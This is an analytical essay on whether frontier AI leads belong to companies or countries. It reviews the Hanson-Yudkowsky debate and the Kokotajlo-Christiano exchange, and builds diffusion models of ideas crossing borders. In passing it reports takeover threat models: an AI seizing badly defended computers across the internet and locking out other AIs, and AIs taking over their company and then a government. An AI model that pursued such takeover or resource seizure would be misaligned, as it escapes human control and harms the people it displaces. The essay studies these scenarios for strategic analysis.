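# Why leads in frontier AI may belong to countries rather than companies

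## What it means for an AI lead to belong to a company or a country

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time, and a company leads when its models reach a given level of capability before anyone else's. How long the lead lasts depends a good deal on how fast other companies learn what the leader knows, and on which companies learn it first.

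Suppose a company in San Francisco finds a training method that gets the same results with half the compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. If the company still has the method to itself after a year, the lead belongs to the company. If everyone has it within three months, the lead belongs to nobody for long. But if two competitors across town have it after three months, while companies in Beijing and Paris still lack it at the end of the year, the lead belongs, in a useful sense, to the United States, even though no American company can count on keeping it. No government has to plan this or even notice it, since the method spreads this way when know-how moves more easily within the country than out of it.

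### Leads, lags and idea gaps

A company lead is the time by which one company is ahead of the next company in any country. A national lead is the time by which a country's best company is ahead of the best company in any other country. If company A reaches a capability level in January, company B in the same country reaches it in April, and the first foreign company, C, reaches it in October, then A's company lead is three months and the national lead is nine months.

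By definition, the national lead is always at least as long as the company lead, because the best foreign company can't be closer to A than the closest company of all. Even without any leaks, the national lead would be longer if the second-place company were in the same country as A. So a nine-month national lead and a three-month company lead don't show that A's ideas reached B, because B may have worked everything out alone. Arguing that the lead belongs to the country requires looking at how B caught up, and at whether the country stays ahead when A falters and B takes the lead.

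People often conflate three other quantities. The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The idea gap is the number of useful research ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. Time at the top is how long a model or a company holds the highest score.

A made-up example shows how the idea gap differs from the lag. Suppose capability depends only on how many useful ideas a company has. Company A has 100, company B has 88 of the same ones, and each adds 4 a month. The idea gap is 12, and the lag is three months because B needs that long to reach 100. By then A will have 112, so if both companies keep this pace for two years, A will lead throughout and B will stay three months behind. Now suppose better tools triple both companies' pace to 12 ideas a month. An idea gap of 12 would then be a lag of only one month, and a three-month lag would be an idea gap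 of 36.

Time at the top is the least informative of the three about who is ahead and by how much. If two companies release models in alternate months, each may hold the top score for a month at a time even though neither is more than a few days ahead in the laboratory.

### What "local" meant in 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long run of blog posts about who would keep the gains from an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of a 2011 rematch. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be fast and also "local", meaning that one project, possibly a small one, would pull away from the rest of the world, because the gains from an AI rewriting itself would stay inside the project. Hanson expected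 the gains to spread over many systems and firms, because most progress comes from small innovations that many people make and share. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent.

"Local" in this sense describes a single project outgrowing the rest of the world, and has little to do with geography. An industry of five evenly matched companies would not be local even if they were all on the same street. Because the distinction is between one project and the whole world, it has no category for a country.

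The idea of a national lead did come up in passing. Writing about nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things atom by atom, Yudkowsky asked whether it would spread across many countries as computers had, give one country a huge and perhaps temporary advantage as the Manhattan Project did, or let a small group outrun everybody. Six days later, writing about AI itself, he compared a single runaway system with a worldwide economy of AI systems improving together, and left out the case of a single country. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, had already raised that case in November. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would fail to nationalize a firm on the verge of such a lead. A company's lead would then become the country's because the state took it. Leakage between neighbouring companies also produces a national lead, but it does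 so without nationalization and leaves the lead spread over several companies.

Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of his position objected to "fast", while Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate, objected to "local". *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page, quotes Hanson to the same effect. He did not dispute that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's, and the issue for him was how fast one AI system would grow relative to everything else. Many people nevertheless remember the debate as an argument about speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it that way, with a gradual revolution on Hanson's side and a lightning-fast one on Yudkowsky's. That account is partly right, since Yudkowsky did speak of weeks or hours and Hanson did compare AI with farming and industry.

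Yudkowsky wrote, in the posts he and Hanson collected, that his argument would hold equally well for a takeoff lasting two years. Hanson replied that if the AI came into view after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

Speed and locality can vary separately. The world economy could double every month with every company sharing in the growth, or one company could slowly pull ahead over twenty years, protected by good patents. A national lead is possible at either pace, but speed changes how much a delay matters. Yudkowsky imagined software copies of human researchers that think ten thousand times as fast as people. A state that got an improvement to them fifty minutes before its rivals would gain about a year of research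 time, which could put it enormously far ahead in ideas.

Much of this worry is about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead qualifies depends on what its holder can do with it, so no set number of months defines one. A six-month lead might be enough in the middle of a takeoff, though it isn't in chatbots. Either a company or a country could in principle hold such an advantage. If several companies in one country shared the same advances and were all far ahead of companies abroad, the country could have the makings of a decisive advantage even if none of its companies did. Someone would still have to bring those companies together before the country could use it.

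### How an advance gets out

In November 2008 Hanson drew up a list of factors that widen or narrow the margin between the best competitor and the rest. The margin narrows when competitors can see one another's work, follow the same standards or depend on one another for inputs. Owning shares in one another gives them a reason to pass on information, and legal barriers may stop them from doing so. The list takes no account of which side of a border a competitor is on, and the national claim turns on exactly that. For today's AI companies the main channels are these:

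- Researchers change employers and bring tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that people carry and find hard to write down.
- California law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, contracts that bar a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set time, so a researcher there can leave one company on Friday and start at its rival on Monday.
- Investors, cloud providers and chip suppliers deal with several AI companies at once, and what they learn from one customer may shape what they offer the next.
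- Companies and universities publish papers, and some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.
- Competitors imitate a product once it is on sale, sometimes by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities.
- Spies and disloyal employees steal trade secrets, valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential and that the law protects from misappropriation.

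Economists call it a spillover when one company benefits from another's research without paying its full cost. The diffusion delay is the time between one company's discovery and another's use of it, and it need not be the same for a neighbour as for a company abroad. Employees can take what they know to a new job across San Francisco without a visa, but a paper posted online is available in Beijing as soon as it is in Palo Alto.

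### Which companies, and which countries

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In the data behind the index, it assigns each developer a country. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI count as American. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai count as Chinese, and Mistral as French. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

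Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom, since its parent company is Californian and DeepMind began in London. The choice can determine which country leads. According to Epoch AI, the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. In the same data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0, compared with 150.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days earlier, and 152.0 for GPT-5.2, released in December. The margins of error overlap, so the order isn't certain, but if Gemini were counted as purely British, Britain might have taken the lead from the United States in November.

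An American company owns Google DeepMind and decides what happens to its models, so hardly anyone would call the laboratory British. For the spread of know-how, however, ownership may not be the most important fact. A researcher in the London office works under British employment law, and the other employers she can join without moving house are also in London. A government deciding whom it can regulate and an economist studying where ideas leak could reasonably give the same laboratory different nationalities.

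Z.ai is hard to classify for another reason. Epoch AI credits some of its models jointly to Tsinghua University, and a university has its own reasons to publish what a company might prefer to keep secret.

### The two conditions

The way know-how spreads can make the lead belong to a country only if advances spread faster inside the country than across its border and the country produces more of them than its rivals.

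A country's lead can be shorter than the time its ideas take to reach other countries. Suppose that companies in the same country share every useful idea at once, and that an idea takes twelve months to cross the border in either direction. Suppose also that the home companies together find 6 ideas a month and the foreign companies find 2, with no duplicates. The foreign companies lack the last twelve months of home ideas, so the idea gap is 72. The home companies lack 24 foreign ideas, which leaves them a net advantage of 48. Each side adds 8 ideas a month, counting its own new ones and the year-old ones that arrive from the other side. At that rate, the foreign companies need six months to add 48 ideas, so they are six months behind.

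In general, the home country's net advantage in ideas is D × (h − f), where D is the border delay in months and h and f are the numbers of ideas found each month at home and abroad. If both countries find 4 ideas a month, the advantage is zero, even if ideas spread freely within San Francisco and few get out. With a 12-month delay, for example, each country would have 48 ideas that the other lacked. If D is zero, the home country has no lead in ideas even if it finds three times as many, because its rivals use each one on the day it appears. If ideas take time to spread, but no longer to reach Beijing than the office next door, a foreign company is no worse placed than a domestic one, and any remaining lead belongs to a company rather than a country.

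The border need not be equally tight in both directions. In Epoch AI's data, most of the DeepSeek and Moonshot models have open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly offer access to theirs without releasing the weights. If foreign ideas reached the home country at once while home ideas still took twelve months to get out, the six-month lag in the example would become nine. Even with equal output, 4 ideas a month on each side, the foreign companies would be six months behind. A country that keeps its secrets while its rival publishes can get by with a smaller advantage in output, or none. (Open weights don't reveal everything about how a company trained a model, so the real asymmetry is probably milder than this.)

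Real ideas differ in value, and laboratories often find the same one independently, which would shrink all these numbers. Compute is a bigger complication, because a country with far more chips than its rivals could stay ahead even if all its ideas reached them immediately. Its lead would then not depend on how know-how moves among its companies.

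## The case that one company can keep its lead

A lead can belong to a country only if ideas spread from the company that found them to other companies nearby. Some writers on AI expect the most valuable ideas to stay within the company. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for this rests mainly on how AI systems work, while a later one by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo rests on how companies and spies behave. Neither was trying to settle whether leads belong to companies or countries, but if they're right, one company in San Francisco could stay far ahead of the others even if the city were full of AI companies.

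### Improvements that make more improvements

Yudkowsky explained self-improvement by comparing it to compound interest. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate, a man buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year. He plans to spend the $500 each year and renew the bond whenever it matures. After fifty years he would have spent $25,000 and would still own a $10,000 bond. If he had reinvested every payment in bonds at the same 5 percent, he would own about $115,000 in bonds.

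Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that human researchers add to knowledge without changing their own brains, while an AI that rewrites its own code improves the system doing the research. He expected this loop either to stall, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to accelerate rapidly. Gradual progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

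Hanson replied, in his collected posts with Yudkowsky, that ordinary economic growth is full of such feedback loops. For example, cheaper transport allows a more specialised economy, which then builds better transport. He added that being able to write a model of explosive growth is little evidence that such growth will happen. A simpler objection is that improvements can compound across a whole industry just as well as within one company. If every company's AI helped to improve every other company's, the industry would take off together and no company would pull ahead.

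Companies in the same town can share a good design more easily than they can share compute. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet or rents a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new machines. An AI that has seized a computer can also keep other AIs off it.

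Yudkowsky also doubted that everyone else's combined size was a good guide to how fast they could catch up. He argued that a thousand scientists who have read all the papers in a field between them, and who talk to one another, are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect them directly. He thought people use large groups for hard problems because they can't build one human with a much larger mind.

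### Why other systems couldn't use the gains

Yudkowsky argued that one AI cannot easily pass what it has learned to another, and this is the part of his case that bears most on neighbours. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Even if they run the same source code, he said, their thoughts are now effectively in different languages, and somebody has to design a special language before they can trade what they have learned. If their designs also differ, it will usually be easier for each to learn again from raw examples.

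He pointed to the AI field of 2008 as evidence. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but couldn't buy ready-made understanding and plug it into a new program, and only a few algorithms came into general use. He argued that improvements to source code would be just as hard to pass on. A system could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code, so the improvements, and the further gains that built on them, would stay within the system that made them.

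Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. AIs with the same programmers and design might trade what they had learned, and AIs able to do AI theory could explain their discoveries to one another. But he expected the runaway growth to have started by the time many AIs could do this. He also said that anyone who expected sharing to become easier would have to argue for it.

Much of that case now exists. Most leading language models use variants of one basic design, the transformer, and an open-weight model, which a company can download and continue training, is very nearly the off-the-shelf understanding that nobody could buy in 2008. Human researchers who understand an idea from one system can also write new code for it in another, without any translation between the systems themselves. Yudkowsky's barrier therefore looks weak while people do most of the research and competitors build similar systems.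 It could return if a company's AI rewrote itself in a way outsiders couldn't understand.

Hanson had opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that fits Yudkowsky's picture rather well. UberTool develops a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents and keeps everything important to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

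Hanson took Engelbart's failure as support for his view that progress depends on many small contributions, including those from the people who build and use tools. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools hadn't done enough to help the people who were improving them. One case isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but if Hanson is right, a company that works in secret is at a disadvantage because it is cut off from users.

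### Thirty years of lead in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted his opponents' picture of the future, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had described to him as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Many people inferred that growth would be continuous and spread over many projects, and that no single project would get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project or one AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to.

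Kokotajlo began with war, rating countries on the scale used for chess players, where someone rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could keep shooting down planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. He said he was no historian, but was fairly confident that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world.

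If progress is ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as thirty did then, and at a hundred times the pace the same change takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. On this argument, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, and Kokotajlo thought gaps of about a year were normal between technology projects.

The conversion from thirty years to three holds only if everything needed to use a lead speeds up along with the research. An air force needs factories, fuel and trained pilots as well as a design. If the factories, fuel and pilots still take two years to put together, a four-month lead will be over before anyone can use it. The historical examples are also all of great powers. Germany in 1939 had steelworks and an army, which an AI company with a thirty-year lead in software would lack.

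Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world put together. In his model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard each idea it finds, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose the leader finds 5 ideas a month and hoards them all, while twenty other projects each find 4 and publish half. Every month the leader gains its own 5 and the 40 public ones, making 45. Each of the others gains the same 40 plus the 2 it kept, making 42. The leader pulls ahead of every rival by 3 ideas a month even though it finds only 5 of the 85. (Kokotajlo conceded in 2021 that a leader can gain in ideas while its lead in months shrinks.)

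A company can only build up a stock of secrets if they don't leak, and Kokotajlo didn't expect spying and leaking to speed up nearly as much as research, because they would still involve people working in companies and governments and using much the same internet. Suppose an important secret gets out of a company once a year. Today the company can build up at most a year's work between leaks, but if research ran ten times as fast, it could build up what would now take ten years. A thief may still get all of it at once, so the lead also depends on how well the follower can use what it steals. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still didn't have a bomb until four years after the United States.

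Kokotajlo's most direct comparison between a company and a country came from British history. As he remembered it, England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise anyway. He thought this happened because a whole economy is much larger than one AI project and has far more ways to leak. If he's right, countries are worse than companies at keeping secrets, and a national lead should be more fragile than a company's. But the English case shows only that a country couldn't keep its technology to itself for thirty years or more. The technology could have spread across England in five years and reached France in fifteen, and England would still have had a national lead in the meantime.

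Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies going quiet early in the takeoff, backed by large investments or government money. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He compared that with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At the pace he started from, 10 to 100 times as fast, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so his figure is about three times too high unless he was assuming a further acceleration. Six months would match the thirty years of his historical examples only if progress were sixty times as fast, so the lead is long enough in the upper part of his range but falls well short in the lower part.

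### Selling the output and keeping the method

A company that keeps its work secret gives up its customers. Kokotajlo thought a company could afford this for about five years, because investors and parent companies already tolerated long periods of losses. He noted in 2019 that DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent roughly a billion dollars a year.

Investors may not be that patient in a boom. Suppose one company sells nothing and has $100 billion to spend evenly over five years, while a competitor starts with $10 billion of annual sales, doubles them every year and spends it all on research. Both spend $20 billion in the second year. In the third, the competitor spends twice as much as the first company, and its total spending overtakes the first company's. The faster the economy grows, the sooner a competitor can catch up this way, so the years of losses that investors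 accepted in 2019 are a poor guide to what they would accept in a takeoff.

A company can both use a valuable secret and earn money from it by selling access to its model. The model stays on the company's own servers, and customers pay for answers to their questions or for completed tasks without receiving the model's parameters, the training data or the methods that produced it. By contrast, anyone who bought a steam engine in the nineteenth century, including a rival, could take it apart. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell most of their models through this kind of access.

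The company could also keep its best model for its own research and sell customers last year's model. It could refuse to let competitors use the product for AI research, though this would be hard to enforce. These options make the commercial version of the argument considerably stronger than Kokotajlo's version, in which companies rely on investors' money.

Selling access to a model hides the method much better than selling a machine would, but competitors still benefit. They can train their own models on its answers (distillation), and the launch shows them that the capability is possible, which may save them months of trying approaches that don't work. If the product makes researchers more productive, it will do so at competing laboratories too, unless the seller finds a way to keep them out.

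### What draws a leader further ahead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo listed forces that could shorten or extend the lead of a project that hoards its ideas. Lost sales, spies, hacking, leaks and defections could shorten it. On the other side, he listed the value of having ideas that nobody else can use and three advantages of being ahead: talent and investment flow to the project that everyone knows is leading, more users supply more data, and big companies can lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete.

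User data is a partial answer to Hanson's doubt about UberTool. If good tools need thousands of small insights from users, a company that runs its model on its own servers can collect many of those insights itself and doesn't have to share them.

The other advantages don't affect domestic and foreign rivals equally. A US licensing rule might slow down American companies without affecting Chinese ones, so an American leader that lobbied for it could increase its lead over domestic rivals but not over Chinese ones. Hiring can have a similar effect, because the easiest people for a San Francisco company to attract often work at another company in San Francisco. If the leader hires the runner-up's best researchers, its lead over that company grows, but the country may have no more good researchers than before. If the leader then runs into trouble, the country has a weaker second company to fall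 back on.

Kokotajlo also suggested that research might be very unevenly distributed. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the world finds 100 useful ideas a month. The company finds 30 and keeps them secret, and everyone else publishes the other 70. After a year, the company has 360 ideas that its rivals lack, and its rivals would need about five months to find that many.

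Five months could be decisive if progress were extremely fast, but at ten times the industrial pace it would equal only about four years of progress at the old rate. The others could also stop publishing, which would cut the company off from most of the world's new ideas. Kokotajlo offered the 30 percent figure as a judgement, without deriving it. Five equally productive companies would do at most 20 percent each, so the front-runner would need to be well ahead of its competitors to meet his condition.

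### Staff who can leave

Secrets are hardest for a company to keep when they are in its researchers' heads. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument includes defections, but it is mostly about leaks and spies, and he assumes that their pace depends on human habits that won't change much. Resignations may be no more frequent in a takeoff than they are today, but a researcher who leaves after a year of very fast progress takes far more new knowledge with her. The competitor that hires her can ask her questions, which a spy with a stolen file usually can't do, and can have her lead the rebuilding of what she remembers.

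Kokotajlo's own account of research weakens his case further. He answered the objection that other projects could form a coalition and shut the leader out by saying this would be difficult, because AI progress comes largely from rare, talented individuals talking face to face. If so, a competitor may need to hire only a handful of them. He added that a successful coalition could itself count as a single project, but if a coalition of American companies had a decisive advantage over everyone else, its lead would look a lot like a national one.

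The company can make leaving less attractive with high pay and shares, and can divide up the work so that few people know the whole method. The pay and shares are expensive, and dividing up the work prevents the conversations that Kokotajlo considered so productive.

He has since said, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that security experts at major AI companies told him they assumed the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their companies. This isn't evidence of any particular theft, and the Soviet bomb shows that stolen knowledge can take years to use. But the assumption casts doubt on a plan that depends on keeping leaks rare. Kokotajlo, whom Lawfare describes as a former OpenAI researcher and now executive director of the AI Futures Project, has also co-written *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap that favours much less secrecy. In it, the United States and China become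 highly transparent about AI research so that they don't race each other.

### A company inside a leading country

Christiano, as Kokotajlo quotes him in the 2021 review, found it believable that a major world power could get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small bodies often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company taking over the American government from within, rather than going to war with it. The company would use AI to improve its lobbying and activism, perhaps with some dirty tricks. He usually assumed that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

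If that can happen, a company's lead still matters even when its country has one too. The country's army, factories and data centres would supply what the company lacked in the comparison with Germany, and whoever controlled the company would control all three. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running up to a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. Because copies of the same AI share the same values, he counted about ten minds with the power to decide almost everything.

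The review asserts that such takeovers are common but doesn't go through cases, and a government has obvious ways to resist one. It can regulate the company, break it up or nationalise it, which Shulman expected an American president to do and which Kokotajlo's own scenario allows for. Domestic competitors could resist too. A company three months behind the leader could lobby the same senators with nearly equal tools, and would have good reason to warn them about what the leader was doing. The leader's chance of capturing the state would then depend partly on its lead over domestic competitors, even if the nearest foreign company were years behind.

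## The case that the lasting lead is a country's

In 2019, Kokotajlo used Christiano's picture of the future to argue that one AI project could hoard its ideas until nobody could catch it. In a series of replies, Christiano said he thought a country might be able to do this, but not a company, because a company needs too much from everyone else.

### What a hoarder gives up

Christiano objected that most technology projects depend heavily on other people's private innovations, which they pay for. In the earlier example of a hoarder and twenty other projects, the hoarder can use 45 new ideas a month and each of the others can use 42. If the twenty also license their unpublished ideas to one another, each can use all 80 of the group's ideas, while the hoarder still has 45. The hoarder then falls behind each rival by 35 ideas a month instead of gaining 3.

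Kokotajlo answered that a hoarder could keep its own ideas and pay for access to the others'. It would then have its own 5 ideas a month plus their 80, and would pull ahead again for as long as its money lasted. Christiano expected the money to run short, because a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on more research and compute, while one that refuses to sell falls behind in both. He thought this would hold even if every innovation in the world were public, because a project would still have to buy physical equipment. He also disagreed that AI progress comes mostly from rare, brilliant people talking to each other. He thought most of it comes from compute, energy, data and other software, much of which a company has to get from the wider economy.

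Kokotajlo granted that in a fast enough boom, newer investors would soon outspend a hoarder's backers. But he suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and put the revenue into a project that kept all its ideas secret. The project's funding would then grow along with the AI industry even though it sold nothing. A hoarder could keep up this way, but only as a state project.

Christiano also pointed out that having more compute than everyone else combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, and that a body of that size is a coalition of states rather than a project. Another participant in the discussion counted how many times a project would have to double to match the world economy. One that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would need about seventeen doublings. AI companies now spend far more, but a company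 spending $100 billion a year would still need ten, while the United States, with roughly a quarter of world output, would need two.

Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of who can take over what. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of its income and population, by Kokotajlo's rough guess, and ruled the region three years later. Cortés also had many local allies and brought diseases to which the Mexicans had no immunity, so it's hard to say how much of his success came from better technology.

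Christiano's concession about major powers, which Kokotajlo later quoted, fits this reasoning about size. He expected such a power to be able to pull ahead over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. He had made a similar distinction five years earlier in a guest note in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, though during a war they may stay within one country or coalition, because selling a technology also strengthens the enemy. Even in wartime, he expected countries to form coalitions and share technology inside them until only a handful of factions were left. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

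A lead that rests on size, taxes and armies would belong to a country even if its companies learned nothing from each other. Christiano's argument therefore supports national leads, but not the claim that ideas reach neighbours first. That claim needs an account of how long ideas take to travel, and Kokotajlo's correction of his own mistake is a good place to start.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

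While revising his 2019 post, Kokotajlo found an error that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused the number of ideas a project has hoarded with the time its rivals need to catch up. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

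He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds earlier will still be three seconds ahead on the motorway. Similarly, if every project keeps everything to itself and innovates faster the more ideas it has, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays the same.

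In practice most projects don't hoard all their ideas. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration. The leading car gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the leader has 360 ideas that its rival lacks. The world publishes 9 ideas a month, the leader finds 1 more for itself, and the rival finds 0.9. The rival gains 9.9 ideas a month, so it is about three years behind. Then all three rates rise tenfold. A year later the leader is 372 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 99 a month, so it is less than four months behind.

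Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He told one commenter that the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite of his original conclusion. That may be too harsh on the original conclusion. Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in months, and Kokotajlo said that it might. If a lead of 360 ideas in weapons would have won a war before the speed-up, a lead of 372 should win one after it, provided the leader has time to build the weapons.

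The correction counts most heavily against a project that makes only a small share of the world's progress, because nearly everything that helps it also helps its rivals. Most single companies are in that position, but a country doesn't have to be. If a country's companies make 70 percent of the world's discoveries and foreigners have to wait for them, much of the world's progress at first helps only that country's companies.

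### Two countries

Kokotajlo's model includes projects and a public pool of ideas but no national borders. Adding them takes only a few more variables. The extension and its numbers are this report's illustration, not Kokotajlo's.

Suppose the home country's companies find H ideas a month and foreign companies find C, for a total of W = H + C. No two companies find the same idea. An idea takes h months to get from one home company to another, f months from one foreign company to another, and n months to cross the border in either direction. (Here h and f are delays, not numbers of ideas as in the simpler formula earlier.) The leader finds a ideas a month, its best home rival b, and the best foreign company c.

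The leader has all its own ideas. It lacks the last h months of ideas from the other home companies, which is (H − a)h ideas, and the last n months of foreign ideas, which is Cn. Its home rival lacks (H − b)h and the same Cn, so the leader is (a − b)h ideas ahead. Every company gains W ideas a month, counting its own and the older ones that reach it from elsewhere. Dividing by W therefore turns a lead in ideas into a lead in months:

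Lead over the home rival = (a − b)h ÷ W

The best foreign company lacks (C − c)f ideas from other foreign companies and Hn from the home country. Comparing that with what the leader lacks gives:

Lead over the best foreign company = [(H − C)n − (H − a)h + (C − c)f] ÷ W

Let H be 70 and C be 30, with a = 30, b = 20 and c = 15. Ideas take three months to spread among foreign companies. The other two delays vary:

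| Months between home companies (h) | Months across the border (n) | Lead over the home rival, in months | Lead over the best foreign company, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.9 | 4.05 |

If ideas take three months to reach a rival at home and nine months to reach companies abroad, the home rival is about nine days behind the leader and the best foreign company is nearly three months behind. If ideas spread abroad as quickly as they do at home, the lead over the foreign company shrinks to two weeks, even though the home country still makes 70 percent of the discoveries.

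Now suppose the home companies become more secretive towards each other, so that ideas take nine months to spread among them, while the border delay stays at nine. The leader's lead over its home rival triples, but the country's lead, measured from the leader to the best foreign company, falls from 2.85 months to 0.45. It falls because home companies now wait as long for each other's ideas as foreign companies do, while foreign companies still share theirs with each other within three months. The best foreign company also overtakes the leader's home rival.

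Secrecy can lengthen both the company's lead and the country's if it also keeps ideas from foreigners. If the border delay rises to eighteen months, the national lead is 4.05 months. Each extra month of delay at home sets the leader back H − a ideas relative to the best foreign company, and each extra month at the border gains it H − C. Both amounts happen to be 40 here, so tighter security lengthens the national lead only if it adds more months of delay for foreigners than for domestic rivals.

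A home rival's lag can never exceed h, whatever the other numbers are. The leader can find at most all W of the world's ideas, and the rival can find as few as zero, so (a − b) ÷ W is at most 1. Within h months, the rival will have every idea the leader has today, so the limit holds even if some ideas are worth far more than others. A company whose secrets last six months among its neighbours can't be more than six months ahead of them in ideas, however talented its staff. A foreign company can be up to n months behind.

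In this model, the country's lead depends little on which of its companies is ahead. If the leader slumped to 20 ideas a month and its home rival rose to 30, they would swap places and the national lead would stay at 2.85 months. If the leader closed and all its researchers joined the home rival without becoming less productive, the national lead would eventually rise to 3.45 months, because researchers at the same company don't have to wait for each other's ideas. But if those researchers all joined the best foreign company instead, that company would end up almost two months ahead of the home country.

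Faster research doesn't shorten these leads, measured in months, as long as the delays stay the same. If every company finds ideas ten times as fast, the leader's advantage in ideas and the speed at which others catch up both rise tenfold. Kokotajlo's hoard lost most of its value in months of lead because it was a nearly fixed stock of secrets from when research was slower, whereas here the companies keep replacing old secrets with new ones. The lead would shrink while research was speeding up, because rivals working at the new speed would be catching up on ideas from the slower months before. It would then recover.

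The model's most important omissions are compute and differences in how well companies use an idea once they have it. A foreign company with many more chips could match the leader while knowing less, and a home company with few chips could fall behind while knowing just as much. Bostrom thought a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. Larks, a commenter in the reading group that KatjaGrace ran, asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another commenter answered that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was going to lose. A country with more chips and more experienced engineers could have a much larger lead than the delays alone would give it.

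### Keeping the border closed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that the lead that matters is a country's. His 2024 essay Situational Awareness treats AI as a contest between the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. He estimated that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and he expected Western laboratories to be well ahead in them. He thought that within a few years this advantage might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger.

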